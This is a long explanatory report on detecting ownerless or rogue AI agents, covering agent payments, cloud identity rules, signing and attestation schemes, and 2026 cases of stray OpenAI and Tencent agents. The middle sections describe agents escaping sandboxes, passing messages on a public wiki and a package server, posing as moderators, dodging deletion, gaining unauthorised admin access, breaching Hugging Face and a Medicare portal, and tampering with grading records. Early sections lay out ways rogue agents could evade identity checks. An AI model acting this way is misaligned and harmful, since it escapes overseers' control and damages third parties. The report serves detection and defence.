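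| x402 | The wallet has enough money | Nobody | A wallet with money in it |
| Lightning, at a seller without accounts | The money has arrived | Nobody | A wallet with money in it |

Card and cryptocurrency payment systems partly overlap. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google have all joined the foundation that oversees x402. The payment companies Stripe and Tempo launched a rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, in March 2026, and Visa contributed a version that uses cards. According to the data company Dune, this protocol lets an agent approve a spending limit once and then make many tiny payments without recording each on a blockchain, so a defender tracing payments would see fewer of them. Dune also reports that Visa has released a tool that lets agents pay by card from a command line. An agent can therefore buy quickly and unattended while still paying with a card in somebody's name.

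That name is sometimes missing. Shops sell some prepaid gift cards without asking for identification, and online sellers accept bitcoin for gift cards, so an agent with a crypto wallet could make small purchases by card.

### Rules on who may rent a server

A government could make sellers of computing power check their customers. On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, modelled on the "know your customer" checks in industries such as banking. The proposal aimed to stop foreign hackers from using American servers and did not mention ownerless agents.

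According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024), a law firm's summary, companies would have had to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a business. The requirement did not cover Americans, so a seller would first have had to determine which customers were foreign. An ownerless agent could have claimed to be American, and whether the rule caught it would have depended on how much proof the seller demanded.

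The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a covered service had no coherent scope and that the proposal lacked adequate standards for a compliant programme. The Department of Commerce seems never to have finished the rule. The policy archive AGORA, with text collected in March 2025, lists the department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed but not final. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule, order 14110 on AI, in January 2025. The other, from 2021, concerned the misuse of cloud services by foreign hackers and was the main basis for the identity checks.

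India went further in April 2022, when its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to record customers' validated names, addresses, contact details and reasons for renting, and to keep these records for five years. Because such rules don't apply everywhere, rogue agents that could copy themselves between countries would presumably move to a seller that isn't required to collect these details.

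Without a law, sellers set their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its developer interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for one human helper to open accounts for a large population of agents.

### Where an ownerless agent could hide best

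Rogue agents don't necessarily hide best where there is the most legitimate activity. Far more genuine commerce runs on cards than on x402, but a card payment provides evidence about the payer beyond behaviour. An agent that acts exactly like Muse still needs a card that some bank issued to someone. At a seller that takes cryptocurrency without asking who the customer is, behaviour is nearly all the evidence there is. Ordinary agents, scripts and fake traders all behave much as an ownerless agent would, so even a modest amount of their traffic can be enough to hide one.

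Lightning payments are probably harder to trace than x402 payments. Individual Lightning payments don't appear on the public blockchain, so a defender who found one rogue copy could not follow its money the way Ling and colleagues followed wallets on Base. The copy would still have to run on a server, though, and hosts such as LNVPS can shut down a machine once they have a reason to.

A buyer can evade identity checks by using a stolen account. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models, which could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Rogue agents could do the same, and the seller would see a customer with a verified name.

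Stolen accounts don't last, because victims notice the bills. Suppose a population of rogue agents runs 1,000 copies, each on its own stolen account, and the average account lasts 30 days. It has to steal about 33 new accounts a day to stay the same size. If banks and cloud companies cut the average to 10 days, it needs 100 a day. The population could still survive the checks, but it would have to keep committing crimes instead of buying what it needs.

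Front companies last longer. A willing person can register a business, pass every check and hand the account to an agent, which then looks like any small firm's software. Checking beneficial owners, as the American proposal would have required, might only reveal that person. Still, investigators would have someone to question, and an agent whose accounts depend on a cooperative human is not fully ownerless. Investigators would learn less from someone who sold their identity once for a small fee and knows nothing about what happened afterwards.

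Abandoned and escaped agents can keep using a real owner's account, so they need neither theft nor a front. A dead owner's card keeps paying for the server until the bank closes the account or the card expires, while a crypto wallet has no expiry date. An agent that escapes with its company's cloud credentials looks to the seller like a customer in good standing whose usage has risen slightly. Whoever checks the company's bill is most likely to catch it.

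## How were the stray OpenAI agents of 2026 found?

One way to catch a stray agent is to check a company's cloud bill. Another is to search the open web, because agents that post on websites leave traces that strangers can read. In 2026 outsiders found groups of AI agents that had strayed during training or testing at OpenAI and at the Chinese company Tencent. Both companies could eventually confirm or correct the searchers' conclusions, so the cases are a rough natural experiment in detection. They show who noticed the agents, what people first took them for and how long it took to connect them to an owner. None of these agents had to support itself, so the cases are only an indirect guide to finding agents that have no owner.

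### Spam on a forgotten wiki

DSEwiki is a roughly 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. On 24 May 2026 AI agents began to post lists of links there, and by early July they had left about 18,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they signed with 3,700 names. The agents made up the names themselves, and one agent could have used several, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents there were.

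Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues published their findings on 4 September 2026 in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the researchers concluded that they came from inside the company and were working on timed research tasks, each a series of questions about public data. OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet without writing to it, but they got around the limits on their access and used the wiki to trade answers.

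A human moderator removed the agents' wiki posts as spam on 2 June, nine days after the first ones appeared, according to the programmer Willison's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Spam was a sensible guess, since spammers often dump links on old wikis.

Starting on 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or roughly 77 an hour, on a site that had averaged two a year. They began writing messages to one another, and some posed as the site's moderators. The real moderator kept deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent noticed this and made a backup page with a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would survive longer.

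The agents' activity would have been easy to detect because the wiki normally received only two edits a year. At that rate, about a quarter of one legitimate edit would be expected in six weeks, so the agents produced practically all the activity. Even a simple edit counter would have raised an alarm on the first busy day. The agents stayed hidden because the wiki was neglected and the few people who looked at it had no reason to suspect AI agents. Those who might have recognised the agents had no cause to visit the wiki.

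Somebody at OpenAI apparently did look at the wiki. The site publicly logs its visitors' internet addresses, and Von Arx and colleagues found that the first visit from an OpenAI-related address was on 21 June. The agents had posted on 26 of the 30 days before that visit. They stopped the day after it, except for a return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, the wiki had visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses.

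The public heard nothing until the researchers published, 75 days after that first visit. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. Reuters also reported that some investigators who wanted to look further had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

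### How the researchers looked

Von Arx and colleagues came to this wiki through a broader search. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the researchers used several methods to look for other agents loose on the internet.

Willison describes how the researchers started from what a restricted agent could do, rather than what it might look like. Such an agent could post only to certain kinds of website, so they asked Kimi K3, a language model, which kinds those might be. Its answers included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then used a script to ask it for well-known examples of each kind. UseModWiki, an old program that the German site's software appears to be based on, was second on the model's list of wikis.

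This approach improves the odds before any test begins, because it picks out places where stray agents would account for much of the activity. Checking visits to Microsoft Clarity's 979 shops would have meant sifting through more than 500 million sessions for a single day, whereas a search of dormant wikis only has to find pages that changed when nobody was using the wiki. But agents that have to earn money would gain little from a dormant wiki, which has no customers, so the same search would probably miss them.

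The posts alone did not establish whose agents had written them. Some of the agents' internet addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean and Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's came from what they wrote about themselves, the visits from OpenAI-related addresses and the sudden stop that followed. OpenAI later acknowledged the wiki.

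Willison suggests that so many agents may have chosen the same obscure wiki because the model learned about it in training. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If he is right, copies of a rogue agent could share meeting places without agreeing on them first, and a defender who questioned one captured copy might learn where the others go.

### From one wiki to a dozen other sites

The researchers published their data along with the report. Within hours an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, was sharing other sites where agents had posted, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. This method linked copies by their shared traits, and it worked because the traits were so rare. One page on the wiki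 was called DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5, a title a person is unlikely to have chosen by chance.

Wiedermann-Möller belonged to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord that soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Von Arx and colleagues added ten sites to their own report. On 9 September, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, put the number of new sites at 12 or more. The counts overlap because at least one site, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, appears in both Axios' and Nolan's accounts.

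Most of these finds were small. Agents had edited the chemistry wiki nearly 30 times between May and July. They had used simple text-sharing sites to exchange more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded tens of thousands of agent requests for a single campus news address. Some of the newly found activity came from before and after the weeks the first report covered.

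Axios cautions that much of this lacked independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. The volunteers could read the agents' posts but could not see who was running the agents. Once the names and phrases were public, a hoaxer could copy them, which made confirmation even harder.

Nobody knows how many sites the searchers missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two search teams could do the same by comparing their lists. If one team found 10 sites, another found 14, and 7 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 14 / 7 = 20, of which the teams would have found 17. This method assumes that the teams search independently. But the volunteers were looking for the same names and phrases, so they would all miss a site where agents used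 neither, and the estimate would be too low.

### The alert of 27 June

Meanwhile, an alarm went off inside OpenAI, but staff decided that it did not require them to stop anything. Von Arx and colleagues think this case, which OpenAI described in a technical report in August, involved a different group of agents from those on the wiki. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately but were leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages.

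On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries connection points on a network to see which of them answer, as intruders do to find a way in. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

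OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons, but the most likely one is that people expect agents in a hacking test to probe things. A port sweep that would have looked like an attack from an accountant's laptop looked like normal work from these agents. This is the clearest case from 2026 of legitimate agent activity explaining away a warning sign. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly identified the agents and their owner. But they misjudged whether the agents should have been doing this, which they could not determine from knowing the owner.

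The agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before the alert. They kept it until 5 July, when responders found an unauthorised account after the server had failed under the load. OpenAI rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents soon found a new way out of the rebuilt system, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

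Other people at the company had also seen signs of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was. The German wiki's visitor log suggests that many people at OpenAI were also reading the wiki on 26 June, the day before the alert. OpenAI had thus come across agents passing messages three times in about a month, but apparently nobody connected the sightings in time.

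Hugging Face could see the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and neither could have identified the agents so quickly alone.

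OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This suits OpenAI because a false alarm would only delay its own tests. A cloud company that paused its customers' servers under the same rule would soon lose those customers.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Only whoever runs the model can read that reasoning, so neither Hugging Face nor the wiki's moderator could have used this method.

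### A Medicare portal in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the portal's staff noticed anything in June, they do not seem to have recognised it as the work of an AI agent. If the agent had attached a signature tying its requests to OpenAI, the delay might have been shorter.

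Some of the wider activity was visible in public data. In late September, a team at the firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours searching this data for signs of OpenAI agents targeting the Australian government and other organisations. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026) describes the results. The team used copies of requests in web archives, public reports from a link-scanning service, and posts from the German wiki. One post, from 21 June, connects the wiki to Australia. In it, an agent signing itself ResearchHelperY asked the others for prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency.

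Majid and colleagues found that agents had reached a test version of the institute's website, though as far as they know only public data came back. Agents also made requests that went beyond research, including some for exposed configuration files on a climate website and others meant to make a US Department of Education database return more records than it should. The team did not find that any of these attempts had succeeded.

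They could not rule out that sensitive data had left without a public trace, because some of the services the agents had used kept no lasting record of what passed through them, or kept one that outsiders could not read. The German wiki's record also has smaller gaps. It saves only edits of more than 64 characters, and Von Arx and colleagues could not recover a few of the deleted pages.

### A fleet on Tencent's cloud

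The volunteers made their next large find much faster. On 4 October Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on agents that had been trying since 28 September to get information out of Amap, Alibaba's map service. The full account, *We found a Chinese fleet* by Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), followed on 14 October. The agents were looking for harmless facts, such as which entrance most visitors to a zoo navigate to. They left traces on a public service that scans web links and publishes the results. The volunteers recorded 2,818 attempts, most of which failed, and found no sign that the agents were coordinating.

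The agents were still running when the preliminary report came out, and they seem to have read it. The volunteers found, in a place where the agents had been storing results, a message that appeared to refer to the report. They responded by adding text to their page that was invisible to people but that a visiting agent's tools would read. The text advertised a service that would fetch data from the web on request. The volunteers ran the service with the help of a Claude agent and used it to question the visiting agents.

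One agent replied that it was an automated research agent whose operator was checking a fact about a tourist site. Later it wrote that it was running in a "Tencent hysandbox", a closed test environment, and declined on security grounds to describe the environment further. This matched the technical evidence. The agents' code was running on Tencent's cloud, in a set-up consistent with that of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI unit, and their calendars suggested an East Asian time zone.

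Other agents in the fleet identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, but Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken. Anyone relying on those statements alone could have blamed the wrong company, so investigators were partly lucky that the German wiki's agents correctly named OpenAI.

Tencent responded on 16 October that it had been using the agents to evaluate third-party models and had not intended them to browse in this way, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). Hunyuan added that the activity did not come from its own models and that its review found no deliberate targeting or coordination. The volunteers had therefore identified the right company. Their evidence about Hunyuan's set-up is compatible with Tencent's statement, since a company can run other developers' models in its own test environment.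 The Straits Times does not name those developers, but identifying the agents' principal requires only knowing that Tencent was running them.

Tencent's statement came 18 days after the first recorded activity, whereas the report that named OpenAI came 103 days after the first post on the German wiki. By October the volunteers knew what stray agents looked like and which public records to watch. The Tencent case also shows that searching in public has a drawback, because agents can read about their own discovery and change their habits. Agents with a reason to hide would have more motive to change than agents looking for information about zoo entrances.

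### Agents with a reason to hide

Most of the clues that identified these agents came from their having an owner, or from their making little effort to conceal it.

| Clue | OpenAI's agents on the wiki | Tencent's test agents | Ownerless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they wrote about themselves | Named OpenAI, correctly | Some named Claude, probably wrongly; one named a Tencent test environment | Could write anything |
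| Where they connected from | Amazon, DigitalOcean and Tor | Tencent's cloud | Whichever host they rented from or broke into |
| An owner's reaction | OpenAI-related visits, then a sudden stop | None needed to trace them | None |
| A company's confirmation | After publication | Two days after the full report | Nobody to give one |

OpenAI's review of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in also found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers, though some had tried to tamper with records to fool the software that graded them. The agents on the wiki wrote in readable language under distinctive titles. Ownerless agents that expected defenders to shut them down could avoid public message boards altogether.

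The lack of an owner would not make such a population stand out either, because from outside, an owner who stays silent looks the same as no owner. The volunteers have already collected posts on many sites that no company has claimed, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about the German wiki for more than two months after its agents' first apparent visit. If ownerless agents had left some of the unexplained posts, the volunteers would have had no way to tell.

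The cases are also a biased sample, because each left something to find. No outside search could have found the message board that began on OpenAI's package server on 12 May, because it was on a private network. Outsiders learned of it only through the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's disclosures. Companies can watch their own networks, and volunteers can watch public websites, but an ownerless agent on a rented server would be on neither OpenAI's network nor Hugging Face's. If it worked through email, private chats and payments, as the iLands agents mostly do, it would leave volunteers very little to search.

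## What can an agent prove about its owner and its software?

The volunteers who traced Tencent's agents learned who ran them partly by asking the agents, some of which probably named the wrong model. Identity schemes try to replace such answers with evidence that a stranger can check. Nearly all use digital signatures. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. A program with the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the message was signed with that private key and hasn't been altered since.

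A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed the message. To learn more, a website needs evidence linking the key to a person, a company or a particular program. The schemes differ mainly in who provides that evidence, and some provide none.

### Signing web requests

Websites already use one such scheme, Web Bot Auth, in everyday traffic. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out its current specification. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. A signed visit has four steps:

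1. The operator publishes its public key in a small file, the key directory, at a fixed address on a domain it controls.
2. The agent adds three lines to each request it sends. One contains the signature, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one gives the address of the directory.
3. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles traffic for it, fetches the key from that address and stores a copy.
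4. The website checks the signature and the expiry time, and records the visit under the directory's address.

The signature has to cover the domain the agent is visiting, so a site can't replay a signed request on another site as if the agent had sent it there. But it needn't cover the page or anything the agent submits in a form. Anyone who obtains a request with this minimum coverage can reuse the signature for any page on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because Cloudflare doesn't check whether a signature has been used before.

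Because sites recognise an operator by its directory's address, the operator can change keys without losing its reputation. But if a key is stolen, the operator can remove it from the directory but has no way to warn the sites, which keep accepting it until their stored copies expire. In the specification's example, a copy lasts a day.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature does not show "who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign", or whether anybody authorised the request. An agent can also drop one address and set up another. They don't try to prevent this because they designed the protocol for honest programs that want sites to recognise them.

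An ownerless agent could therefore sign its requests as correctly as Google does. It would need a domain, somewhere to host a small file, and signing software. The signature would show the site that the same key holder had come back, which is useful if the agent behaved badly last time and hasn't changed its address. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same point about agent identity in general, which shows a site who is making a request but leaves the site to decide whether to allow it.

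### Admitting only known operators

A new domain has no reputation, so a site could admit only operators that it or its security company already knows. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category for this, the signed agent, which meets three conditions: an end user generally directs it, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy.

In this arrangement the platform signs the traffic, and a platform can have many customers. Rijo reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which rents out browsers for agents, signs their traffic with one key for the whole service, though Amazon plans separate keys for each customer. A site that checks the signature can tell that the visit came through Amazon's service, but not whose agent it was. A rogue agent's traffic would be signed with the same key as everyone else's. Amazon would know which account had paid,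 so an investigator could ask Amazon.

Cloudflare argues in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (Becker, 2026) that an agent running on a remote computer stands between a website and its user. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a partial remedy from Cloudflare called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

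That would let a site block a rogue agent with an account on a large platform without also blocking a million shoppers. But the ID distinguishes accounts, and an account doesn't have to belong to a person. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition for "trusted agent delegation", whose members it hasn't named. The coalition will take proposals for proving whom an agent works for to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

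### Web Bot Auth at the end of 2026

Web Bot Auth is in use but not yet a finished standard. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in February 2024. Cloudflare proposed the agent version in May 2025, and the IETF approved a working group for it that October. The IETF's *WG Action* notice set the group's first milestone for April 2026, but the group did not adopt its first draft of the protocol until 1 September.

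Part of the delay came from disagreement about what the protocol was for. According to the IETF (2025) minutes of a meeting in Montréal, three participants objected to the documents and wanted the group to define its use cases first. Another participant, Jonathan Hoyland, warned that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address. The September draft deals with this by making sites look up the address and the key together. A site that searched by key alone could attribute a visit to an address whose directory it had never fetched.

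Some proposals would reveal less about the signer. The IETF (2026) agenda for July gave 40 minutes each to Web Bot Auth and a separate draft on anonymous bot authentication. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) lets signers stay pseudonymous by sending the public key with the request, without having to publish it under a name. Meunier and Major also advise against keys that identify an individual, because sites could use them to track people. There are good privacy reasons for these choices, but they mean a standard signature will often not lead to a named owner.

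Adoption grew during the year from almost nothing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and connected from home or local addresses. Google has since begun signing some of its agent's requests, a feature it calls experimental, but it still advises sites to rely mainly on checking IP addresses. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support, and Visa and Mastercard have built their agent payment schemes on the same foundation.

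Some of Muse's requests have carried signatures since October, but Meta has not announced them. Rijo reports that Jérôme Segura, the DataDome researcher who noticed the signatures, also found them on requests from one of Meta's crawlers. DataDome can now verify the signatures, but Segura still considers other detection methods necessary.

Nobody seems to have published what share of all agent traffic is signed, but Arkose's finding that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions had no verified identity disclosure suggests that the share is small. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, "not that it is automated, not that it is human".

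Many agents may never provide a signature. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where a service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Loosemore would turn away software that arrives without a signature through a channel for agents. For software that doesn't declare itself, Loosemore advises limiting the action, such as with a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation.

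A signing system also identifies only the traffic that an operator sends through it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests before the company's test agents posted on the German wiki, but researchers still had to infer from indirect clues whose agents they were.

### From an agent back to its principal

A site that wants to know whom an agent works for needs evidence that someone authorized the agent to act for them. The usual starting point is OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Calendar apps typically use it when they ask to read someone's email.

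Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain how OAuth can work for agents. Suppose Alice wants an agent to manage her calendar. She signs in, and the calendar company's authorisation server issues a token, a signed record of who she is and what its holder may do. The agent sends this token and its own credential to the server, which issues a new token that names Alice and the agent in separate fields. When the agent uses the new token, the calendar service checks the server's signature and can record that the agent acted for Alice.

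Without this exchange, the agent would reuse Alice's token, and its requests would appear to come from her. Many companies do something similar or worse. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. Most legitimate agents inside companies therefore couldn't prove whom they worked for.

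The token proves that an account authorised the agent. How much that reveals about a person depends on who issued the account. A login issued by an employer probably belongs to an employee, but a free email account might belong to anybody, including an agent that signed up for it. In a method called CIBA, the server sends a consent request to a device that the user registered earlier, so an agent working overnight can still ask for approval. An approval proves that whoever controls the device agreed. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could approve requests as fast as agents would make them.

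### Chains with several links

OAuth works reasonably well for one step, but agents also hire other agents. Suppose Alice lets a travel agent spend up to $500 on a trip. The travel agent asks a booking agent to find a hotel for at most $300, and the booking agent passes the payment to a third agent with the same limit. In a full delegation chain, each party would sign the grant it passes on, and no grant could be broader than the one before it. The hotel could then check all the signatures back to Alice's. If the third agent tried to spend $400, the hotel would refuse, even though that agent's own signature was valid.

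No such chain is in general use. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace it back to a person. No token format that records the whole chain is widely deployed, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one service calls a permission "book" and another calls it "write", neither can easily check whether a grant has widened.

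*AIP* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in March. It listed seven properties that agent identity requires and found no existing solution with more than four. It proposed its own tokens, which combine the agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and a record of where they came from. It also found four IETF drafts from early 2026 that each address part of the problem.

One of these drafts, AIMS, treats agents as workloads, meaning programs running on a server, rather than as users. Each agent would get a short-lived credential as a program and could hold another that ties it to the person or organisation that owns it. The agent would sign the details of each call it made to a service, so a thief who copied its token couldn't use it without the private key. AIMS was an individual submission, and when Otsuka and colleagues read it, its security section still contained only the words "TODO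 Security". A more basic draft on workload credentials is further along. According to the IETF notes from July, it was in a last call for comments and its editors hoped to finish before the next meeting.

Even a good chain depends on what people and software put into it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop a later agent from widening its permissions, but a model may have chosen the original permissions. If Alice's assistant had requested a $5,000 limit when she needed $500, every later check would enforce the wrong limit. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model agents that were supposed to verify each other's credentials occasionally agreed not to. Ordinary code should therefore do the checking, so that agents can't agree to skip it.

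An ownerless agent could fake the start of the chain by generating a key pair, calling it "Alice" and signing itself a grant. Every signature would still check out. The chain proves something about a principal only if someone trustworthy has confirmed that the first key belongs to one. A bank can do this, as it does for Google's signed payment mandates when the customer pays by card. Governments could do it more generally. Otsuka and colleagues think that the digital identity wallets the European Union requires for citizens could extend to agents. An ownerless agent would then need a person to lend it an identity.

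A chain can also outlast its principal. If Alice dies, the grants she signed remain valid until they expire or somebody cancels them. Short expiry times limit this problem, but living owners then have to give approval more often.

### Registries that need no owner

Some developers want agents to have identities without a person behind them, which is easy to arrange on blockchains. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives an agent an entry in a public registry where others can find it. A crypto wallet controls the entry, so a person, a company or an agent with its own wallet could register.

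*Toward Web 4.0* describes ERC-8004 alongside two related standards. ERC-8126 covers self-registration and verification, and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. ERC-7857 represents an agent as a unique blockchain token with an encrypted description attached.

An entry like this proves continuity. A customer who has bought five good articles from an agent can check that the sixth offer comes from the same key holder, which benefits honest agents and their customers. The entry doesn't prove who the key holder is, or that different entries in a registry belong to different parties. One rogue population could register a thousand agents and have them recommend one another. Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments were between linked wallets, so this is reasonable to expect.

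Proof-of-personhood systems try to stop people from opening many accounts by checking that each account belongs to a different human. *Toward Web 4.0* explains why this doesn't work for agents. An agent has no body to make it unique, so somebody would have to define its uniqueness by its model, operator and declared abilities. A rogue population could easily change all three, at least on paper.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol does not use a blockchain but has a similar weakness. An agent publishes a card that lists its name, skills and login requirements, and the publisher can sign the card. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party confirms any of the card's contents.

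A registry becomes more informative when outsiders add signed statements. Under the web standards for verifiable credentials, an issuer such as a company or a licensing body signs a claim about an agent, which the agent can show on request. One draft for agents, did:trail, has separate types of identifier for organisations, agents and self-signed identities. A site could then tell from a self-signed identifier that nobody else had vouched for the agent, although under most of today's rules the same would be true of plenty of harmless agents.

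### Proving which program is running

Attestation concerns an agent's software, not its owner. SPIRE, a tool that companies use to issue credentials to their own programs, uses the simpler kind. An administrator first registers the details each program should have. SPIRE runs a helper on every machine, and when a program asks for a credential, the helper checks details such as the user account it runs under, a fingerprint of the software package it came from and the cloud machine it is on. SPIRE issues a short-lived credential only if these match the registration, so a stray process on the same machine can't get another program's identity just by asking for it. Block, the payments company, uses SPIRE's identity standard together with OAuth in production.

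This would help against escaped agents. If a company's agent copied itself to a rented server, the copy would fail SPIRE's checks and couldn't renew its credential, so it would lose access to the company's systems when the credential expired. It could still deal with anyone who never asked for the credential. An agent that misbehaved inside its approved package would keep passing, because SPIRE doesn't check what the model has decided to do. Otsuka and colleagues find that every other current method also authenticates a token, certificate or package, not the model, its instructions or its next action.

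SPIRE relies on the organisation that runs the machines, but secure hardware lets an outsider check a program on somebody else's machine. As a program loads into a secure enclave, like the one that EigenCloud's cartoonist Sovra runs in, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. A remote customer compares this fingerprint with the one they expect. Any change to the code produces a different fingerprint.

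The customer has to know the right fingerprint, which usually requires someone to publish the code and others to read it. For many agents, the enclave would contain only the harness, because the model runs on another company's computers. The chip's signature covers the code but doesn't identify who rented the machine.

### Proofs for an agent whose host may cheat

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, December 2025) assumes that the host, whoever controls the machine, is dishonest. The assumption is reasonable because developers have posed to customers as their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, and others allegedly altered agents' outputs to advertise crypto tokens.

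The framework begins with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's components, such as its model, instructions and tools, and the kind of proof a checker should demand for each. Every output then comes with proofs that those components produced it.

Grigor and colleagues focus mainly on agents' calls to model companies' servers. They use Web Proofs, in which a notary certifies the record of an encrypted exchange between the agent and a server. The agent can then show that a reply came from that company's server without revealing private details, such as its password for the service. A call with a Web Proof typically took less than three times as long as a direct one. For public information such as market prices, a relay inside secure hardware added less overhead and was usually good enough. They combined the two methods in a trading agent that produces a proof for each decision.

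A proof like this could have tested some Tencent agents' claim that they were Claude, because a record of their exchanges with Anthropic's servers would have been hard to fake.

Grigor and colleagues designed VET on the assumption that the model company and the other outside services behave as they should. VET also doesn't stop the host from delaying or withholding results. If a trading agent made ten trades and its host revealed only the six that made money, all six proofs would be valid, but the customer would have a false picture of the agent's skill. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only to have authenticated agents' outputs, and leave full independence from the host to future work.

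Attestation doesn't identify an agent's owner, and an ownerless agent might benefit from it more than most. Its customers could check that the hosting company hadn't tampered with its work and that no hidden person had written its replies. Attestation could even be evidence that no one is in charge of an agent, if the attested code gives nobody the power to intervene.

### What happens when a network demands identity

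Few people have measured how much these checks help when agents are under attack. Nguyen and Husain (2026) did so in a simulation published in November, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. They created eight organisations resembling universities, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid. They then ran 14 kinds of attack on two of the organisations, generally 75 times each, using five AI models and five wordings. A panel of five AI models judged whether the defences had stopped each attempt.

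Nguyen and Husain added the defences one layer at a time. The share of attacks stopped is an average over all 14 kinds of attack, but they inferred some of the values for three kinds from how the checks work.

| Defences in place | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Identity: every request needs a valid signature | 49% |
| Trust: a member organisation must have issued the certificate | 61% |
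| Attestation: the model, tools and instructions must match the approved ones | 76% |
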